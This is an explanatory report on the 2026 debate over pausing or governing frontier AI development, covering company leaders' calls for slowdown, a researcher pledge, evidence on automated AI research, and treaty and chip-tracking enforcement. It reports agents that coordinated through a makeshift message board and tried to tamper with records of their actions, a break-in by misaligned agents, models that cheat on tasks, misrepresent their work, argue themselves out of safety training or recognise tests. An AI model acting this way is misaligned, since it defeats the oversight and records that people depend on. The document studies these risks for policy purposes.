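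Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually force a company to do so. He was tentative about the remedy, writing that it "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (quoted by the blogger paddo, 2026, in *I Agree With Jacob*).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year, or 100 times the British limit for the public. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, like the others in this debate. In his reply, he defended Anthropic as trying its best and did not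 ask for any policy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) made his own call to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

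Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently or deceive people well enough for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models can do both, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. But he said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

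| Person | Request | When or on what condition | Action without waiting for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Voluntary slowdowns, mandatory safety requirements and international coordination | Slowdowns until developers share safety requirements | OpenAI withholds further scaling "as needed" |
| Coxon | A temporary ban on improving models | If the problem requires it | Resigned |
| Amodei | Slower improvement of models under common limits | Agreement among companies in democracies, then between governments worldwide | Anthropic admits outside evaluators |

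Anthropic committed on its own to only one of the three steps in Amodei's plan, the evaluators. The other two depend on competitors and governments. Anthropic had similarly argued in June that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" than a joint one because it would mainly change who leads, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic had each already stopped some work alone. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face break-in, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on September 2 that Anthropic had paused some training.

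Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours of his essay. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo observes, the two agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban and Amodei wanted to keep building.

Amodei later became more specific about the law he wanted. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five elements of Amodei's proposal, which include outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden some state laws, so on this point he had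 moved toward the bill's critics.

### Do these calls serve the companies' interests?

A company that warns its product could end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Skeptics have long suspected that such warnings are partly advertising, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in September. A slowdown could also benefit whichever company is ahead, because competitors would have less chance to overtake it.

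*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the most detailed case against Amodei's plan. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, including rules that would make competitors adopt tests and audits it already uses. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

Karpf doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the penalties are severe. Karpf argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. He would prefer that government agencies enforce existing law more aggressively. His objection is much stronger against a voluntary scheme than against a legal requirement with public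 funding, and Amodei does want governments to require the evaluators at other companies.

Curi and colleagues quote New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A company's position on a specific bill is therefore better evidence of what it wants than an essay by its chief executive.

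Coxon is harder to dismiss as a salesman. He insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company too. Critics found signs of a planned campaign. The Wall Street Journal quoted him in an exclusive article 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. paddo replies that people who leave with a message often arrange publicity, and that this has no bearing on the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's account.

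The 2025 interviews are also evidence that the fear is sincere and not only marketing. The participants were anonymous, so they had little to gain by promoting their employers, yet most considered automated AI research a severe risk. The interviews are not evidence that the fear is accurate, however, because people who expect very powerful AI are more likely to join these companies.

Slowing down would also cost the companies money. Martin reports that AI stocks fell after the September calls, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay the company's share offering. Unlike agreeing with an essay, delaying an offering has a real cost. Self-interest may still shape which slowdown a company supports, even if its leaders are sincere about the danger. Proposals that mainly burden competitors deserve the most skepticism.

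### A pledge to stop work together

Signing a statement requires little sacrifice from an employee, especially if the employer has endorsed it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a promise that would require much more. Each researcher would promise to stop working on more capable AI for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier company made the same promise. The suggested companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could keep the promise by taking leave, walking out, or coming to work and doing only safety research.

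The proposal was inspired by biologists who had agreed to halt work on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. It starts with a survey asking which values of N and K, if any, researchers would accept. Organizers would then collect pledges on a secure website. They would publish the number of pledges from each company without naming the company, and reveal the signatories' names only if every company reached N.

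The condition is meant to solve a coordination problem. Suppose a researcher values a joint stop at 10 points and expects to lose 4 points in pay and career prospects by taking part. If she stops alone, she loses 4 points and gains nothing. If enough others stop too, she gains 6 points overall. She would therefore refuse to go first but might gladly join the others, and a conditional pledge lets her say so without risking stopping alone.

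It does not remove the temptation to cheat. Once enough others have stopped, she could return to work, get most of the 10 points and avoid the loss of 4. Publishing the names would help, since breaking a public promise might damage her reputation by more than 4 points. But the researchers who care least about their standing with colleagues would be the most likely to go back to work.

Requiring N signatures at every company protects each group from losing ground to a rival, but it gives every company's staff a veto. If each of the seven companies independently had an 80% chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would reach it would be 21%. Dropping the two Chinese companies would raise that to 33%, but some American researchers might then refuse to stop. N is also hard to set, because a walkout by too few people might barely slow development, and a high threshold might never be reached.

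The practical obstacles are just as serious. Participants could lose their jobs, and many could not afford months without pay. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of top AI talent in the US was educated abroad. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who is fired generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor, far less than the six months a stoppage would last. In China, researchers might also attract government scrutiny and face consequences beyond losing a job.

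Organizers would have to check that each signatory works at a frontier company without alerting the employer. The proposal has no solution to this and says there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. A leak before the trigger would expose signatories to the consequences of walking out, even though they had not yet done so.

Its author argues that even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that governments can't rely on the industry to regulate itself. But researchers might decline to sign because they don't want to stop, because they fear for their visas, or because they don't trust the website. The initial survey could distinguish these reasons if enough people felt safe answering it.

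The author was looking for someone else to run the project. Researchers' power to slow development by walking out may be shrinking. One reader objected that progress might depend more on computing power than on people. The author replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that their time to have a major impact might be running out. A walkout would slow research less as AI agents become able to do more of it.

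## Would a pause reduce risk more than continued development under rules?

Company staff who ask for more time assume it would make AI safer. Other researchers think rules could remove much of the danger while development continues, and that a pause might create new dangers. The two groups disagree about how well people would use the time, whether safety research depends on stronger models, and whether rules can stay effective under competition.

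### From the 2023 letter to the warnings of 2026

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use that time to develop shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped, and in July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI.

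Nineteen current, former and future presidents of AAAI replied in April with a letter that does not mention a pause. They acknowledged that AI could make errors, give biased advice, threaten privacy, help criminals and affect jobs. They wrote that researchers were already working on these problems. They wanted governments to "insightfully regulate applications" and fund research on large models, and they wanted companies to give universities access to their systems.

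The October 2025 statement on superintelligence covered less research than the 2023 letter but set no end date. Its early supporters included Bengio, Russell, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Many of them still wanted AI tools for medicine, energy and education. Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures first. But it would have the same effect as a ban on any developer who couldn't meet the conditions.

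By September 2026 the main worry was automated AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned that AI might soon make years of progress in months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. They wanted governments to find out what companies are automating and to prepare ways to constrain it, including the option to pause particular research in data centers, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

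Two other researchers went further that autumn. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, called for an immediate pause in AI development. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim this figure is precise. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that nobody can call self-improving AI safe while its risks are so poorly understood. He wants people to understand the likely outcomes before anyone starts the process.

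### The case for a pause

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Methods for controlling AI lag behind its abilities.
2. Some failures of control would be impossible to undo.
3. More time would let safety work catch up.
4. Therefore, developers should stop making AI more capable until it does.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to security tests and meant them to work in isolation. The agents instead built a makeshift message board, used it to coordinate their work, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

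Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that automated research may speed up the growth of AI's abilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond.

The second premise is that some mistakes with AI might be hard to reverse. A company can recall a faulty drug, but it might not be able to recall AI agents that have copied themselves onto other people's computers. Similarly, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people would still have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient, however quickly it was designed.

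Irving thinks that several fundamental debates about AI will remain open until it is too late to change course, so people have to act before they are settled. If people can resume development after an unnecessary pause but can't undo a catastrophe, this uncertainty favors stopping. His version of the argument therefore doesn't depend on proving that control methods will fail.

But the conclusion also requires an unstated premise, that a pause would not add more risk than it removes. Defenders of continued development mostly dispute that premise and the third one.

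### The case for governed progress

Governed progress also rests on several premises:

1. Safety researchers need capable models to study.
2. Rules can stop dangerous projects and let useful ones continue.
3. AI's present harms need regulation with or without a pause.
4. Chips and ideas would accumulate during a pause, so AI could advance suddenly when it ended.
5. Therefore, development should continue under rules that can stop a particular project.

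The AAAI presidents emphasized uses of AI that a broad pause might delay. They wrote that AI already helped with thousands of cancer screenings a day and had revealed the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins in two years. Another reason to avoid delay is the argument that longer lives could justify accepting some risk.

A rule can be much narrower than a pause. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require robust monitoring before a company continues to develop an automated research system, or require the work to be done on computers with no internet connection. Auditors could work inside the company, as federal inspectors do at American nuclear plants. A project that failed these requirements would stop, while a hospital could continue to improve its software for reading scans.

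These rules go well beyond the AAAI presidents' proposal to regulate applications, which would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Some supporters of continued development under rules, including Pachocki and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, accept that those rules now have to cover companies' internal work.

The premise about present harms doesn't favor either side. A freeze on training leaves existing models in use, so a biased hiring tool would remain just as biased. The signatories of the 2023 letter also asked for new regulators, audits and legal liability for harm caused by AI, but governments could adopt all of these with or without a pause.

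### Would people use the time well?

Suppose researchers need two years to learn how to control the next generation of AI, which will arrive in one year. A one-year pause would give them enough time. If automated research meant the next generation would arrive in six months instead, the pause would have to last 18 months. It would have to last even longer if companies lost revenue during the pause and dismissed some of their safety staff.

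Past pauses give mixed evidence. The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research led to containment rules within a year, while the three-year pause in gain-of-function research ended without settling how large the risk was. The DNA researchers had a clearer task, because they already knew how to build more secure laboratories and weaken bacteria.

AI researchers have no comparable agreement about what they need to achieve. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing security flaws to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes.

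Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because people imagined different outcomes. Some may have pictured an AI much like today's that hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily. Others may have expected one that runs robot factories but still reasons in ways people can follow. A third possibility is an AI whose concepts humans can't understand. He says asking people to guide such a system would be like asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. Better cybersecurity would help greatly with the first kind of AI but very little with the last.

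Conitzer rightly treats this confusion as a reason to want more time. But it is also a reason to doubt that six months would be enough, especially if Irving is right that the deepest debates will stay open for years. A short pause would probably do the most good if developers spent it on work they already know how to do, such as repairing test environments and improving the systems that monitor agents. A pause that waits for a full theory of superintelligence could last indefinitely.

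### Does safety research need stronger models?

Later models have failed in new ways, which gives some support to Amodei's argument that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. Conitzer isn't sure that researchers clearly anticipated several of the failures of the past two years. He cites "self-jailbreaking", in which a model trained to reason argues itself out of its safety training. GPT-4 could hardly have shown this problem, because it did not reason at length before answering.

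This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A pause would stop developers from training more capable models, but researchers could continue to study existing ones. According to Chan and colleagues, existing models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, which gives researchers plenty to study. A pause on large training runs could also free computing power for safety experiments. Researchers would need stronger models only after they had solved the problems in existing ones, or if the remaining dangers appeared only in more capable models.

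Some supporters of continued development hope that stronger AI will do the safety research itself, as Anthropic's agents did on one narrow problem. Conitzer welcomes such help but calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms. If people leave all later alignment work to an AI, creating that AI is the last alignment work they do, and nobody would be able to correct it later if its aims were wrong. He considers reliance on this method a "Hail Mary". His impression is that even enthusiasts for the approach do not feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

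His objection does not apply to AI assistants whose work people check. But existing models can already serve as such assistants, so supporters of continued development would have to show that stronger ones would help safety researchers more than they would speed up everything else.

### How large would the jump be after a pause?

An overhang is the gap between the AI that existing chips and ideas could support and the AI that developers have built. Suppose the largest training run triples in size every year. If a two-year pause stops training but chipmakers keep working, the first run after the pause could be nine times as large as the last one before it. If researchers also found ways to get twice as much out of each chip every year, the effective increase would be 36-fold.

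AI would be no more advanced at the end of those two years than without the pause. But developers would have skipped the intermediate models, in which a dangerous ability might first have appeared in a milder form.

Automated research makes the problem worse. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If the company had nine times as many chips, it could start with nine times as many.

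There has never been a general pause in frontier AI, so nobody has measured the overhang that would follow one. Companies are now investing a larger share of US GDP in AI than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined, so the stock of chips could grow quickly during a short pause. During a longer pause, investors might stop paying for data centers meant for models that nobody could train, though demand from users of existing models would sustain some construction and chip orders.

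A gradual restart could prevent most of the jump after a pause. Governments could let the largest training run grow at most threefold in any year. Most experts in GovAI's 2023 survey favored gradual increases in computing power. But a limit on training size wouldn't cover better algorithms, so Chan and colleagues also suggest limits on how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period. After a long pause, companies with idle chips would have strong reasons to lobby against such limits.

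Supporters of a pause can also reply that AI might advance suddenly even without one. Whether progress accelerates once AI research is fully automated depends on what economists call the returns to research effort. At a value of 1, the growing AI workforce exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so progress continues at a constant rate. Above 1, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those values held and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half.

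These estimates rely on limited data and simplified models. Still, they weaken the overhang objection, which assumes that AI would advance in manageable steps without a pause.

### Do rules hold under competition?

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause suggests that competition can lead companies to abandon voluntary rules. But a pause is also a rule, and companies would lose more by following it, so they might be even more tempted to break it.

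Conitzer uses game theory to work out when two developers would both choose not to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage *r* to both. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get 0.

With *r* at 3/4, each developer does better by starting, whatever the other does. But if both start, each ends with −1/2, while each would get 0 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that people in the industry often describe. With *r* at 3/2, a developer loses more than it gains by starting, so neither has a reason to start.

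Conitzer also considers the opposite assumption, that a second project adds no danger. This would be true if self-improving AI either always destroyed humanity or never did. The cutoffs in the table follow from his payoffs.

| Damage from one project (*r*) | If the damage adds up | If a second project adds no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
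| Between 1/2 and 1 | Prisoner's dilemma: both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

Conitzer illustrates the bottom right case with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If either lights a candle, the whole house could burn down. A tenant who expects the neighbor to light candles anyway may as well enjoy some too. Both would be safer without candles, and neither would light one if they trusted each other not to. Conitzer thinks AI companies may have drifted into the bad outcome because they got used to racing when the technology was less dangerous.

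In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by breaking an agreement, so there has to be a penalty for breaking it, whereas the tenants only need good reason to believe each other. Neither remedy works well if companies disagree about the danger. A company that believes *r* is 0.3 will start regardless of what its rival does, even if the rival believes *r* is 1.5.

One advantage of a pause is that a limit on the size of training runs leaves little room for interpretation. Under a more flexible rule, a company can argue about whether it has crossed the threshold, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's July models showed. But a simple limit can fail to prevent dangerous progress, since automated research could improve AI through better software without a larger training run.

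A pause and continued development under rules also both give someone the power to stop work, which a government could abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written rule might let officials slow every company except a favored one. Competition with China and the difficulty of checking compliance would make an international limit of either kind similarly hard to maintain.

### How close is automated AI research?

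The urgency of a pause depends partly on how soon AI could do AI research without people. Evidence published between August and November 2026 appears contradictory mostly because the tests measured different kinds of work.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations. The researchers gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the result. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

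The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about adjusting a language model's personality traits, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyzes tables becomes less accurate on new data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model access and extra computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

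The agents began with sensible ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches, but went wrong when those ideas failed. In the project on tables, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never fundamentally changed course, although it had 110 hours left. AI reviewers rejected every draft in both projects and identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both used less than half of their $3,000.

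To check whether the model or its software tools had caused the mistakes, the team repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol used up its budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had done the work and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

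METR's two November studies show much faster progress, though mainly on tasks with clear answers. The first, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found the 27-hour limit and the 3.6-month doubling time in tests of public models. If that trend continued, in a little over nine months public models would succeed half the time on tasks that take a month of full-time work (about 167 hours).

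For the second study, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, reviewing performance data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

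| | Kirgis and colleagues | Kinniment and colleagues | METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.8; GPT-5.6 Sol on one project | Public models | Anthropic's released and unreleased models |
| Main evidence | Two open-ended research projects | Tasks scored by how long they take people | Internal company data and interviews |
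| Result | Authors rejected the agents' papers | Half of tasks of up to 27 hours completed | Improvement about twice as fast as before |

In its own tests, METR also found the weakness that Kirgis and colleagues describe. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI's recent mathematical proofs don't show that models have overcome this weakness, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a research question was worth asking.

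The dispute is therefore mostly about how much agents' weak judgment would slow AI research. If agents did four-fifths of the research instantly and people needed their usual time for the rest, research would still go five times as fast. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that faster AI research may not require agents to handle open-ended projects by themselves. Full automation would remove the delay from human work, but people could struggle to keep up well before then.

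Other obstacles could still slow progress. Experiments need chips, training runs can take three months or more, and fields such as biology depend on slow physical tests. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong. Chan and colleagues cite tentative projections that by mid-2028 AI will automate research projects that take months.

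The shadow evaluations are good evidence that mid-2026 models could not run a research program alone. But even the longer of these forecasts leaves less than two years to write and test rules, so the evaluations are much weaker evidence that there is plenty of time.

### Where the two sides agree

GovAI's 2023 survey and OpenAI's partial pause suggest that most people on both sides would stop a project that showed a clearly defined danger. Many supporters of the 2025 statement want development of useful AI tools to continue.

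Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed the AAAI presidents' letter in 2023 and co-wrote the September 2026 warning. The positions are compatible, because the warning favors rules and preparation over an immediate stop. The research organization RAND takes a similar view in a paper that Clark (2026) summarizes in *Import AI 473*. It advises the US to keep its options open and to develop technology for verifying possible agreements.

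They still disagree about what should happen when the evidence is unclear. Irving would stop until developers know more, while supporters of governed progress would usually continue until a test or an incident gave a reason to stop. The more reliable the tests are, the safer it is to continue. Suppose one frontier project in ten would end in disaster without tests, and tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones in time. The risk per project falls from 10% to 2%. If models learn to recognize the tests and the detection rate drops to 50%, the risk rises to 5%.

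A pause could reduce the risk by giving researchers time to improve those tests. If a year of work raised the detection rate from 80% to 95%, the risk would fall from 2% to 0.5%, provided that the restart was gradual and companies acted on the results. This benefit depends on having rules after the pause, because without them developers would have better tests but no obligation to stop when a model failed.

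Stopping on evidence of danger also requires someone outside the company to see that evidence. Outsiders can't weigh the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard measures of automation to governments and outside auditors, so that a decision to stop doesn't depend only on the company that would lose money by stopping.

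## Could a pause or slowdown be enforced, and how would it end?

A pause would last only if the main developers believed their rivals were keeping to it too. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would also stop. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said something similar in February, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Some of their rivals are Chinese, so a lasting pause would probably need a deal between two governments that don't trust each other, and that deal would need a rule for ending the pause.

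### Why neither side wants to slow down alone

Suppose the US and China each decide whether to slow AI development or race. The table gives invented payoffs, with the US payoff first.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each gains a point by racing no matter what the other does, so both race.

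Verification makes cheating less attractive. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a country that cheats before it gains a lead, and the other country then goes back to racing, so the cheating country gets only 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 3 from complying if *d* is above one third. Inspectors wouldn't need to catch every violation, and sanctions would lower the required detection rate further.

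Racing alone may also be worth much less than 4, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten the country that built it. If racing alone is worth 2, neither country wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word. Each should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, and inspections could provide that confidence.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a country a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. If a breakthrough raised the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 10, inspectors would have to catch about 78% of violations instead of a third. Friedman adds that each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the other side's count of its own chips.

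### A draft agreement led by the US and China

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) includes a full treaty text. The US and China would lead the agreement, other countries would join, and it could last for decades.

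Its first control is a limit on the computing used to train a model. Countries would ban any new training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act calls for closer study. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed the upper limit by mid-2025, but could not retrain them extensively. Officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

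To enforce that limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), which makes this tracking more practical. Large data centers are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues are less sure that clusters of 1,000 chips could be found, and think those below 100 could be quite difficult to find.

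Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so a data center limited to slow cables could serve customers but not train models. Cameras and power measurements would provide further evidence. Scher and colleagues expect tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and any chips they couldn't check would stay switched off.

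The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in some organizations.

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a surprise inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council that approves inspections decides by consensus, and its first members are the US and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Each could still watch the other with satellites and spies, and whistleblowers could get asylum abroad.

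Penalties would start with sanctions and could end with cyberattacks or military strikes on data centers, including those of countries that never signed. The threat might deter a small country, but between the US and China it would risk nuclear war, so each would mostly have to rely on the other still wanting the deal.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computing. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The table applies that rate to a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train when the treaty starts. The last column shows how long training would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep outside the declared facilities.

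| Years after the treaty starts | Operations needed | Training time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3 days |

After a little over four years, the run would need no approval. Officials could lower the limits threefold every year, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computing about sevenfold.

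That is their reason for restricting research, which they call controversial and "normally a bad idea". Research would become much less open, because countries would have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding prohibited work as well as doing it. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, a group small enough to interview, but about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and any of them could come up with a better algorithm. Most of these researchers would have no part in writing the limits, unlike the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and accepted limits they had helped to write.

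American courts might also object. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. Courts haven't settled whether that violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but expect a race to superintelligence to concentrate power far more than those measures would.

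One of the draft's assumptions is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models were capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. Claude now does a large share of Anthropic's research, so even under a ban on new training, capable models could still be used to look for better algorithms. Inspectors would have to check what those models were working on, which Scher and colleagues warned could become very expensive or even impossible.

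### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes how the US and China could delay superintelligence until 2040 instead of reaching it in 2030. The forecasters who wrote it present this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, explains how it would work.

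The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace 98.5% of existing ones. Those chips would go to data centers that each side could audit. Companies would keep training models there, up to a capability limit that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and those systems would work on alignment under heavy guard. If either country hid the remaining 1.5% of chips, the forecasters estimate it would need more than a decade to build a dangerous lead.

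Monitoring equipment would be cheap compared with the data centers. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars. It would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. The equipment isn't ready, though. According to Astral Codex Ten, it will probably take another one to two years, and Friedman notes that many essential systems don't exist, according to the project's own assessment.

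The plan is almost the opposite of the draft treaty on openness. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish "everything but the model weights", the files that contain a trained model, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Outsiders could then check the companies' safety work, and no company could build up a large secret lead. But published methods would also help anyone training a model on hidden chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, completely stopping algorithms from improving might require authoritarian measures, so the plan aims to finish before small computers become dangerous.

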